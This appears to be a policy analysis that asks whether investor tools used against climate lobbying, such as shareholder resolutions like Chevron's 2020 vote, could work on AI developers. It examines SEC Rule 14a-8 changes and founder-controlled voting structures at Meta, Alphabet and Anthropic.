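# Whether climate lobbying remedies transfer to private and founder-controlled AI developers

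## The climate remedies and four ways AI developers differ

Climate lobbying is how companies, or groups acting for them, try to influence government decisions on climate change. Companies lobby directly when they meet officials or answer consultations, and indirectly when they fund think tanks, studies or advertising that shapes opinion. Some of this lobbying favours regulation, and much of it opposes it. Sullivan, Black and colleagues point out in a commentary for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics that business support contributed to the European Union's Emissions Trading System. Since about 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement on limiting global warming, investors and campaigners have built tools for dealing with companies that publicly endorse climate goals while they or their trade associations work against climate rules.

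The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, now face a similar complaint. Several of their leaders have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics accuse the companies of lobbying against laws that might prevent one. The say-do gap is the difference between what a company says about a risk and what it and its representatives ask lawmakers to do. Whether the climate tools could narrow that gap at AI developers depends on what each tool relies on and how closely an AI developer resembles the oil companies, utilities and carmakers that investors had in mind.

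### The climate gap and the tools for closing it

Suppose a company endorses the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2 degrees Celsius, and pays dues to the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest corporate lobbying group in the United States. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the Chamber lobbied successfully for the country to leave the Agreement, according to Trellis' *This is what ‘responsible’ climate lobbying looks like*. The company's own lobbyists may never have mentioned the climate, yet its dues helped to pay for a campaign against a goal it had endorsed. Apple, Nike and the Californian utility PG&E had already left the Chamber over climate policy in 2009.

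Clare Richards of the Church of England Pensions Board told Trellis that when investors raised the problem with companies, the companies kept asking, "what does good look like?" Her fund, the investment managers AP7 and BNP Paribas Asset Management, and several research groups answered with the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, a list of 14 points. A company that follows it publicly commits to lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement, makes a board member responsible, reviews its lobbying every year and publishes the result. If a trade association takes the opposite position, the company is supposed to object openly, withdraw funding or leave. Sullivan and colleagues would add a yearly statement explaining any mismatch between the company's lobbying and its public position.

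Uptake of the climate remedies has been low. Danu Insight, a climate-technology non-profit, studied more than 8,500 listed companies and found that around three-quarters publish nothing about their climate lobbying, as Trellis reported in 2025.

The standard is one tool among several, and they draw on different sources of power:

| Remedy | Who applies the pressure | What it needs in order to work |
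|---|---|---|
| Shareholder resolution asking for a report on lobbying | Shareholders of a listed company | A right to put proposals on the ballot, and enough votes to worry the board |
| Joint engagement by an investor coalition | Pension funds and asset managers | Large holdings, access to management, and a financial reason to care about harm outside the company |
| Review of trade association memberships | Investors who ask for it, managers who carry it out | A list of memberships, a benchmark, and a believable threat to leave |
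| Public scorecard | Research and campaign groups | A benchmark, and public evidence of lobbying positions |
| Lobbying disclosure law | Legislatures and regulators | A law, and an agency that enforces it |
| Lawsuit over misleading statements or harm | Attorneys general, cities, private plaintiffs | A law that forbids the statement, or a proven injury |
| Pressure from staff | Employees and groups that organise them | Public evidence, and workers whom the company would struggle to replace |

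Most lobbying resolutions are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that passes. They work through embarrassment and the fear that investors will next vote against directors. A scorecard has no formal force, but it supplies the evidence that the investors' tools depend on.

### The gap at AI developers

Google offers the closest AI parallel to the Chamber of Commerce example. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim, three leaders of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2025 Legg told Axios that AI "can and should be regulated", according to *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. That year New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which places safety duties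 on developers of the largest models. Two trade groups with ties to Google, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, according to the institute's comparison of companies' positions on legislation.

The trade groups objected that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. Google made a similar argument in a 2025 submission to the US government on its AI Action Plan, saying that the country needs one national framework because separate state rules would fragment regulation and hinder innovation. On this account there is no gap, because Legg said that governments should regulate AI but did not say that New York should.

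One way to check Google's explanation is to look at what it would accept in place of state law. It backs federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, together with a light-touch federal framework, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critic's compilation of company positions. The critic writes that every US frontier developer except Anthropic supports preemption even without an adequate federal framework. But "adequate" is the critic's word, and the two sides dispute how much regulation is adequate. The Paris Agreement settles much of that dispute in climate policy, but AI policy has no comparable agreed target.

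How far a company's lobbying contradicts its statements also depends on whose statements are counted. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said "The biggest risk could be missing out." Google's lobbying conflicts little with Pichai's statements but a good deal with Legg's. The remedies are harder to apply to Meta, because its statements and lobbying agree. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks, and that Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, gave the strongest public arguments against taking them seriously. Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024, and supported preemption. A tool that works by exposing inconsistency would therefore not work on Meta, however much its lobbying matters.

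Anthropic is at the other end, but critics still say its lobbying falls short of its public warnings. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of inconsistent statements compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts the company's lobbying over safety enforcement in California with warnings by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years. Anthropic did push for changes that softened SB 1047. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and in 2025 the company supported SB 53, a lighter California bill, and opposed preemption. Anthropic's lobbying does fall short if the original SB 1047 is the standard, but the company looks like the exception among its competitors.

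A lab's motives are harder to establish than its positions. Labs that warn of danger while building larger models may sincerely want rules that would bind their rivals too, or they may only be protecting their reputations. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) leaves both possibilities open. The climate tools do not depend on motive, because an investor or a scorer can compare a company's statements with its lobbying positions without knowing the reasons for either. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in the United States worked at least partly on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, so there is plenty of lobbying to compare.

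### Who has drawn the comparison, and who disputes it

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's new safety statement to an imagined ExxonMobil statement on climate change. The ExxonMobil statement was excellent and full of firm commitments, but they would take effect only once warming became "a real threat", and the company would keep pumping oil in the meantime. Alexander was writing about the pace of OpenAI's research and did not discuss its lobbying.

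Research on corporate influence has come closer. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways AI companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They conclude that many of these tactics mirror those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The counts deserve some caution, because the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before they discussed their labels. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage, so the counts are weak evidence of how common lobbying is. Their advice on remedies consists of broad principles, such as transparency and binding rules for contact between government and industry, along with evidence that climate activism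 can shift public opinion. It does not cover shareholder resolutions or trade association reviews.

Others have made the comparison in passing or about different conduct. *Canada's next extractive industry*, published by Ricochet, applies it to technology companies' lobbying in Canada, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a version about research funding and image-making.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) disputes the parallel in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that tobacco companies and the industries that copied them sowed doubt about harm and called for more research, whereas AI companies advertise future harm to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. If he is right, the warnings are part of the lobbying. His evidence is mostly that the 2023 warnings came while European lawmakers were negotiating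 the AI Act, and that lawmakers' concerns shifted afterwards. This is consistent with his theory, but also with executives having meant what they said. His argument weakens the climate comparison less than it first appears to, because Sullivan and colleagues already count corporate reports that express climate commitments as indirect lobbying. But it does change what a remedy should aim for, because making a company lobby in line with its warnings would achieve little if the warnings themselves steer lawmakers away from the harms that matter.

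None of these writers assesses whether each climate remedy would work on an AI developer. The arguments for and against transfer must therefore combine their work with that of the people who built the climate tools.

### Four claimed differences

The difference in ownership has shrunk most. Climate investors could file resolutions because their targets were publicly traded, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. But Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. Of those three, only OpenAI is still private. The remaining objection is about founder control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, more than all the ordinary shares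 combined, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, illustrates the risk. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026).

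A second objection is that an AI developer that supports a strict testing law is asking for limits on the thing it sells, whereas Nike could leave the Chamber of Commerce without affecting its shoe business. But Shell and BP are in the same position. Most of the emissions linked to an oil company come from customers burning its fuel, so a serious climate law would limit its main business too. Investors pressed such companies anyway, with some result. Richards named Shell among those that had begun to disclose their climate lobbying, and Danu Insight found more disclosure in energy and other sectors with high climate risk than elsewhere. Disclosure is a modest achievement, and the European gas industry was still trying to weaken the EU's Green Deal in 2020 and 2021, according to research by InfluenceMap that Sullivan and colleagues cite. Even so, the objection does not rule out climate tools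 having some effect on AI developers.

Climate and AI also differ in timing. Warming does more damage with each fraction of a degree, while the catastrophe that AI leaders warn about has not happened. Alexander imagined OpenAI's defenders saying in 2023 that GPT-3 had hurt nobody and that worry could wait. He replied that each new model shortens the time left for learning to control the dangerous ones, so a harmless product can still add to the risk. The contrast with climate is also smaller than it sounds. The worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts speak of risks in the next several years. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* uses this comparison to argue for acting sooner on AI. And AI already causes the kinds of harm Kayser-Bril lists. The lack of a catastrophe so far is still a serious obstacle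 to any lawsuit over catastrophic harm that must prove an injury. It matters much less for a resolution or a scorecard, which need only a statement and a record of lobbying.

The last claim, that frontier AI is an industry of few firms, is still true. Birhane and colleagues define "Big AI" as a handful of companies and name ten, several of which mainly sell chips, devices or cloud services. Danu Insight could compare thousands of companies, so a laggard could be shamed by comparison with many better-behaved peers. AI developers have few peers and a great deal of money. Margarida Silva of the Dutch research group SOMO, quoted by TechCentral.ie in April 2026, says AI firms are following the playbook of the oil and tobacco industries, with the major difference that they are the wealthiest companies in the world.

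Having so few AI developers could also help campaigners, because ten companies are easier to watch than 8,500. The same few companies also fund the same associations. Amazon, Google and Meta all support both Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, so a single departure would probably hurt an association more than Nike's departure hurt the Chamber. A lone dissenter also stands out, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it opposed the preemption that OpenAI, Google and Meta supported. The effect of having so few firms has to be worked out separately for each remedy.

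### The transfer test

Each remedy can be assessed by what it needs in order to work, whether that exists in the AI case, and, if not, whether something else can do the same job. A resolution, for example, needs a ballot on which outside shareholders can place a proposal. OpenAI has no such ballot, so the question there is whether anyone else, such as a large private investor or a state official, can make the same demand of its board and impose serious consequences if the board refuses.

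Passing the test means only that a remedy could work about as well on an AI developer as it does on an oil company. That may not be very well, since Birhane and colleagues judge that campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often fallen short of countering corporate power. Like the original remedy, a substitute must reach someone who can change the company's lobbying and give that person a reason to do so.

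## Shareholder resolutions on lobbying and the plan to end the rule behind them

A shareholder resolution is a written request that a company's investors vote on at its annual meeting. Few shareholders attend, and most vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to include eligible proposals in the proxy materials it sends to every shareholder. Without the rule, an investor with a few thousand dollars in a company would have to pay to reach all the others. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule, so whether resolutions can work on AI companies now depends on whether the rule survives as well as on who holds the votes.

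### Chevron in 2020

In September 2019, more than 200 institutional investors, together managing over $6.5 trillion, asked Chevron and 46 other large US companies to bring their lobbying into line with the Paris Agreement. The investors found Chevron's answer unresponsive. BNP Paribas Asset Management then filed a proposal for Chevron's 2020 annual meeting, and Chevron printed it with a reply under the heading *Stockholder proposal regarding report on climate lobbying*. BNP Paribas asked the board to report within a year on whether and how Chevron's lobbying, directly and through trade associations, was consistent with the Agreement's goal for limiting warming. It also asked the board to report the risks of any lobbying that was not, and the company's plans to address them.

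A company that receives a proposal can try to keep it off the ballot. BNP Paribas filed the same text at ExxonMobil that year, and ExxonMobil told the SEC that the proposal duplicated an earlier one from Boston Trust Walden. SEC staff agreed, according to Governance Intelligence's *ExxonMobil blocks climate change proposals* (2020), because both investors wanted to know how the company's lobbying matched its stated positions. Chevron's ballot included both a general lobbying proposal and BNP Paribas's climate lobbying proposal. The general proposal won 28.6% of the vote and the climate proposal won 53.5%, so Chevron's investors did not treat the two as the same request.

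Chevron's board told shareholders to vote against the climate proposal because a special report would duplicate what the company already published. Chevron listed every trade association it paid more than $100,000 a year, and these accounted for 96% of its spending on associations. The board conceded that Chevron disagreed with some of the associations' positions, but argued that it could influence them better as a member.

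Large investors vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, both backed the climate lobbying report, while a smaller rival, Egan-Jones, opposed it, as Bloomberg's *Exxon, Chevron Chairman-CEO Split Backed by Proxy Advisers* reported. Setting the advice beside the results that Chevron later filed shows how closely the two ran together:

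| Proposal at Chevron, 2020 | ISS | Glass Lewis | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on climate lobbying | For | For | 53.5% |
| Report on petrochemical risk | For | For | 46.0% |
| 10% threshold for calling special meetings | For | Against | 34.3% |
| Independent chairman | Against | For | 26.9% |
| Report on human rights practices | Against | Against | 16.7% |
| Board committee on climate risk | Against | Against | 8.2% |

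This does not prove that the advice caused the votes, since advisers may recommend what their clients already favour. But a proposal that neither ISS nor Glass Lewis supported had no chance of passing, and some failed even with the support of both.

Chevron shareholders voted on the climate lobbying proposal on 27 May 2020, and early reports put support at 53%. Chevron's *Form 8-K* (2020), the filing in which a US company reports important events, gives the final count as 618,290,044 votes for and 538,342,691 against, or 53.5% support. That figure excludes 97.5 million abstentions, in line with Chevron's voting standard. Including them lowers support to 49.3%. The majority also depended on the fund manager BlackRock, which held 127.2 million shares, or 6.7% of the company, and supported the proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In landmark vote, Chevron shareholders demand report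 on its climate lobbying* (2020). If BlackRock had voted all those shares against the proposal, support would have been about 42%.

Chevron published a report in early February 2021. The 12-page report (Chevron 2020) described which board committee oversees lobbying and reviewed the company's main trade associations one by one. Chevron said it rarely agreed completely with any of them, but that its analysis showed they helped advance its views. It credited itself with moving the refiners' association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, from opposing carbon pricing to judging each plan on its merits. BP had reviewed the same association a year earlier and left it over climate policy. Sludge's *Chevron's Climate Lobbying Report is a Joke* (2021) pointed out that Chevron's report mentioned disagreements with its associations without examining any, and the Union of Concerned Scientists'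 *Chevron fails shareholders* called it greenwashing. BNP Paribas had asked for an assessment but left it to management, which found little wrong.

### Why an advisory vote can worry a board

The vote did not oblige Chevron to publish even that, but boards know that investors can vote against directors next. On the day of the Chevron vote, BlackRock voted against two ExxonMobil directors over the company's handling of climate risk, according to Ceres' *At annual meeting, Chevron investors achieve historic majority vote*. A year later a small investment firm, Engine No. 1, nominated its own candidates for ExxonMobil's board. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021) reported that BlackRock and Vanguard, which together owned about 14% of the company, backed some of them, and that at least two won seats.

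The lobbying proposal that ExxonMobil had blocked in 2020 reached its ballot in 2021 and won more than 63% of the vote. *Acting on the climate crisis*, published by the investor coalition Climate Action 100+, lists it as one of five climate lobbying proposals that passed that year. But BNP Paribas had to file again at ExxonMobil after that vote. In *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying*, hosted by the shareholder network ICCR, BNP Paribas said that a scandal over ExxonMobil's lobbying made the report it was seeking more necessary.

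Chevron's directors faced less risk of removal. Wespath, an investor that had already opposed them in 2023, urged shareholders to vote against two directors, Wanda Austin and Enrique Hernandez, saying they had failed to oversee climate lobbying properly. They won 97.4% and 93.7% of the vote, according to the investor network PRI's *Director vote at Chevron Corporation*. In 2020, before Chevron published its report, they had won 96.4% and 95.1%. Most investors who wanted the report were evidently not prepared to remove a director over its quality. Investors can back up an advisory vote by removing directors, as ExxonMobil's board learned, but they rarely do. At Chevron, the threat led the company to publish a report but not to change its memberships.

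### Who may file, and what a company may refuse to print

To file a resolution under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The amounts are small enough for an individual, but the holding period matters at newly listed companies. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares on the day they began trading cannot file there until November 2027, however large their holding.

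The rule gives companies 13 substantive grounds for leaving a proposal out, according to PRI. A company may exclude a proposal that would be improper under state law, that is so vague as to mislead, that the company has already substantially carried out, or that duplicates another on the same ballot. It may also exclude proposals that deal with its ordinary business, including those that "micromanage" the company. In 2020 SEC staff let ExxonMobil exclude a proposal for a board committee on climate risk because it would have dictated how the board organised its oversight. ExxonMobil won permission to exclude six climate-linked proposals that season and failed to get it for one.

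These grounds affect how an investor would have to word a resolution on AI lobbying. If a proposal asked Alphabet to support New York's RAISE Act, the company could object that lobbying on a particular bill is for managers to decide. A request for a report comparing Alphabet's lobbying with its leaders' published statements on AI risk would be safer, since the board would still make the decisions. The report also would not need an agreed target for AI policy, because it would compare the lobbying with the company's own stated positions, as the lobbying proposals at ExxonMobil did according to the SEC staff's description.

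### The SEC withdraws as referee

For decades the SEC's staff settled most disputes over these grounds informally. A company wrote to the Division of Corporation Finance explaining why it wanted to leave a proposal out. If the staff agreed, they sent a "no-action" letter, meaning they would not recommend enforcement if the company omitted the proposal. The letters were not binding, but companies and investors generally treated them as final.

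On 17 November 2025 the Division announced that it would stop ruling on these requests for the 2026 season, except where the objection concerned state law, citing the backlog from a long government shutdown. A company could still get a letter saying the staff did "not object" if it declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff did not check the declaration. Caroline Crenshaw, an SEC commissioner, dissented, saying the new process "effectively creates unqualified permission for companies to silence investor voices", as Mondaq's *SEC will not weigh in on exclusion of most shareholder proposals* reported. On 14 August 2026 the Division stopped sending even those letters. Keel, May and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, consider this step less significant than it looks, because the letters never involved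 review. A company that wants to exclude a proposal must still send the SEC and the shareholder its reasons at least 80 days before it files its proxy materials.

Companies included a larger share of shareholder proposals in 2026, despite their new freedom to exclude them. Reuters found that 66% of known proposals had reached proxy materials by mid-June, up from 59% a year earlier, according to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). But investors also filed fewer proposals. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts 627 in 2026, 19% fewer than in 2025. Of these, 398 (63%) went to a vote, compared with about 460 (60%) in 2025. Environmental proposals fell from 110 to 75 and social ones from 209 to 141, while corporate governance proposals rose by about 21%. The firm suggests that investors moved to subjects that companies could not easily exclude. If so, the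 inclusion rate rose partly because investors did not file proposals that companies might have excluded, and proposals on climate and AI risk are among those they most likely held back.

An investor who disagrees with an exclusion now has to sue. Six did so in 2026, though such suits had been rare for roughly 50 years. Three cases settled, one ended in the shareholder's favour, and two went essentially in the companies' favour, though one of those was still pending in November. When several New York pension funds sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity data, the company quickly agreed to print it. Such a suit is affordable for a pension fund but probably not for an individual who has held $2,000 of shares for three years.

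### The proposal to rescind the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. Its main argument, in the fact sheet *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency over proxy voting. The SEC adds that the original justifications for the rule have not held up, that the rule draws the agency into questions of state law, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own. According to A&O Shearman, the SEC also objects to the cost of responding, the growing number of proposals, and most proposals' failure to win a majority, which it takes as a sign that many serve interests other shareholders do not share.

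A&O Shearman finds the legal claim startling because, if the rule exceeds the SEC's authority today, it has presumably done so for much of its 85-year life. The firm expects a court challenge if the SEC goes ahead. As You Sow (2026), a non-profit that files many climate proposals, condemned the plan two weeks before its publication, saying it would end 83 years of federal enforcement of shareholders' right to raise corporate risks. The International Corporate Governance Network, whose members are responsible for more than $90 trillion, had already objected to the November 2025 change. Sisson and Neervoort's *Letter in Response to SEC Changes* described the change as part of a broader narrowing of shareholder rights.

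The SEC's practical reasons vary in strength. Companies do bear a cost, and Chevron's investors voted down six of the seven shareholder proposals on the 2020 ballot. But the number of proposals fell sharply in 2026, before any change to the rule. A failed vote is also doubtful proof of a fringe interest, because the investors whose proposal was excluded at ExxonMobil in 2020 won a large majority when the question later reached the ballot. At a company whose founder has most of the votes, a failed vote is even weaker evidence of what the other shareholders wanted.

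The SEC's plan also includes a change that would weaken the obvious alternative, in which an investor sends out its own proxy materials. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card normally also authorize management to vote their shares on matters the card does not list. Management now loses that authority over a proposal if the investor behind it gives timely notice, solicits the holders of enough shares to pass it, and proves to the company that it has done so. Many companies therefore print such proposals on their own cards. Under the proposed amendment to Rule 14a-4(c), management would keep the authority however many shareholders the investor had contacted. It would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it intends to vote, and provide a box for shareholders who do not want to hand over their votes (National Law Review, 2026).

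Suppose that holders of 20% of a company's votes return an investor's card in favour of a lobbying report, and holders of 60% return the company's card without ticking the box. Management could cast the whole 60% against the report, although many of those shareholders may never have considered it. The SEC discusses reversing this default as one alternative in its full proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Management could then not cast the votes of shareholders who left the box blank.

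The SEC took comments until 20 November 2026, and the rule remains in force. On 26 November, A&O Shearman thought a final decision was unlikely to affect the 2027 season, when companies will again judge for themselves what to exclude. The position after that is uncertain. The corporate law of Delaware, where Chevron and many other large US companies are incorporated, does not directly address whether shareholders are entitled to a vote on an advisory proposal. State legislatures could settle the question, as could companies in their bylaws. In a controlled company, the person with most of the votes would then have the most say over whether outside shareholders can put anything on the ballot.

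### AI proposals at the large technology companies

Investors have already used the rule on AI. Arjuna Capital, the campaign group Ekō and Open MIC, a non-profit that organises technology investors, asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for annual reports on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and on how well their countermeasures worked. The proposal won 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, with support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Resolutions on Generative AI & Disinformation* (2024). At Apple, a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% after Apple had tried to keep it off the ballot. Before the 2024 votes at Alphabet and Meta, Open MIC advised investors to consider conduct that undermined the companies' commitments,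 including lobbying against AI regulation. This advice came close to addressing the say-do gap, but the resolutions themselves asked about misinformation, so a vote for them was not a vote about lobbying.

In 2026 As You Sow and several religious and ethical investors filed a proposal closer in form to the Chevron one. They asked Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to explain how they would meet their climate commitments while AI was rapidly increasing their electricity use. All three boards recommended voting against it, saying that they already published the relevant information, much as Chevron's board had. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that Amazon said support was lower than for a similar measure in 2025. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have retreated from supporting proposals of this kind amid a political backlash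 against environmental and social investing. BlackRock's shares decided the Chevron vote in 2020, so a resolution modelled on it would now start without that support.

Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the percentage matters less than the chance to signal concern and inform other investors. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, added that drawing attention to a risk may affect the share price. Shareholder pressure has sometimes achieved more, as when Netflix agreed to make its directors stand for election every year. But Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold banks and large emitters to their net-zero promises, closed in May 2026 after concluding that investor pressure "only works at the margins".

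### How super-voting shares defeat a majority

Alphabet and Meta have two classes of voting shares, and their founders hold most of the class that carries ten votes a share. For example, in a company with 1,000 shares and a structure roughly like Meta's, the founder might own 130 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors the other 870 with one vote each. The founder would then have 1,300 of the 2,170 votes, or about 60%, while owning 13% of the company.

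Now suppose that a proposal for a lobbying report wins 70% of outside investors' votes. It receives 609 votes, with 261 outside votes and the founder's 1,300 against it. The company announces that the proposal failed with 28%, almost exactly what Chevron's general lobbying proposal received. Most of Chevron's investors opposed that proposal, but most outside investors supported this one. Even if all of them had voted for it, it would have lost with 40%.

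One can estimate outside support by dividing the reported result by the share of votes that outsiders hold, assuming that everyone votes and the founder votes against. The misinformation proposal at Microsoft was clearly defeated, with 21% of the vote. At a company where outsiders hold about 40% of the votes, the same result would mean that about 52% of outside investors had supported the proposal. Low percentages at Meta and Alphabet are therefore poor evidence that their investors do not care about AI risk.

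The founder's votes can also keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal on a subject that shareholders have recently voted on if it last won less than 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. Those percentages include the founder's votes. At the imaginary company, a proposal submitted for the fourth time would need to have won about 62% of outside investors' votes the year before to stay on the ballot.

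### Which AI companies a resolution can reach

The Chevron resolution worked, to the extent that it did, because the rule gave BNP Paribas a place on the ballot, no single holder could outvote everyone else, and directors had some reason to worry about re-election. Only the first of these conditions currently holds at Alphabet and Meta. Zuckerberg alone can elect Meta's directors, so outside investors can't threaten to vote them out. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have roughly half the votes, so a proposal they both opposed would need the support of almost every other shareholder. Anthropic's founders now control its general vote too, with 50.1%.

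Microsoft and Amazon have one class of shares and no controlling shareholder, so a lobbying resolution could pass at either, as one did at Chevron. Their directors would have some of the same reasons for concern as Chevron's did, but fewer now that the largest fund managers have pulled back. Both companies belong to trade associations that lobby on AI, and either could publish a review of them. But they are involved in frontier AI mainly as investors, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Microsoft's shareholders could use a resolution to ask how the company's own lobbying compares with what it says about AI risk, but they could not oblige OpenAI to answer the same question, because Microsoft does not control OpenAI's lobbying.

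## Who holds the votes at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

An investor cannot reach OpenAI through Microsoft's annual meeting, or Anthropic through Amazon's, so the alternative is to appeal to the developer's own shareholders. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI differ in whether outsiders can vote and how much their votes count.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a prospectus with the SEC, usually on a form called S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which separate the right to share in profits from the right to vote:

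| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
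| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust's financially disinterested trustees choose most of the board but do not vote on ordinary shareholder business, so a lobbying resolution would depend on Class F. The founders' voting power covers the election of the remaining directors and "shareholder proposals generally", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing.

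Class F carries the same percentage of the vote however many shares exist. If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the founders still have 50.1%, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. They also keep it if they sell or give away their own stock. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity and could part with 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' economic stake is already small. Financial Express lists holdings for the seven that total about 1.67 billion shares after the offering, including options. Lichtenberg gives another block of 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, which puts the founders' combined stake at roughly 10%.

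The seven founders each have one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast Class F's 50.1% of the votes. Four founders can therefore decide a shareholder vote at Anthropic, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, need not be one of them. The arrangement has no expiry date. It starts to unwind if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, after which Anthropic waits another 450 days before it takes back the share without payment. Outside shareholders would still have limited influence over the board, because the trust would continue to choose most directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so investors could vote on only some of the remaining seats each year.

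Founder LLC was a late addition. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic released. The first draft gave control to the trust alone, and a later amendment added the founders' share. Anthropic made this change before the public had bought any stock, whereas the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing and are now defending that attempt in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Anthropic's public investors would find a similar complaint harder to make, because the cover of the prospectus described the founders' votes before those investors bought stock.

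### The arithmetic of a lobbying resolution

Suppose a pension fund files a version of the Chevron request at Anthropic, asking whether the company's lobbying matches its public statements about AI risk. Holders of 80% of the Class A shares vote in favour, and Founder LLC votes against. If every share votes, support is:

0.80 × 49.9% = 39.9%

The proposal fails even with the support of four-fifths of the ordinary shares. It would also fail with unanimous support from Class A, which would produce 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

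Even 80% support within Class A is a generous assumption, because the founders also own Class A shares. Each will have about 3.2% of that class after the offering, worth 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Together they will have about 11.2% of the total vote, which brings the founders and the LLC, with its 50.1%, to just over 61% and leaves outside investors with 38.7%. If the founders vote all their shares against the report, support within Class A cannot exceed about 78%, and 80% support among outside investors would be 31% of the total vote.

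Low turnout lowers the figure further. Anthropic defines the founders' 50.1% as a share of all outstanding voting power, so the LLC's votes do not shrink when small investors don't vote. If only three-quarters of the Class A shares vote and 80% of those favour the report, it receives 29.9 points out of the 87.5 cast, or 34%.

| How the shares vote (full turnout) | Reported support |
|---|---|
| 80% of all Class A for, Founder LLC against | 39.9% |
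| Every outside share for, founders against with all their votes | 38.7% |
| 80% of outside shares for, founders against with all their votes | 31.0% |
| Founders unable to agree, 80% of all Class A for | 80.0% |
| Founder LLC for, every Class A share against | 50.1% |

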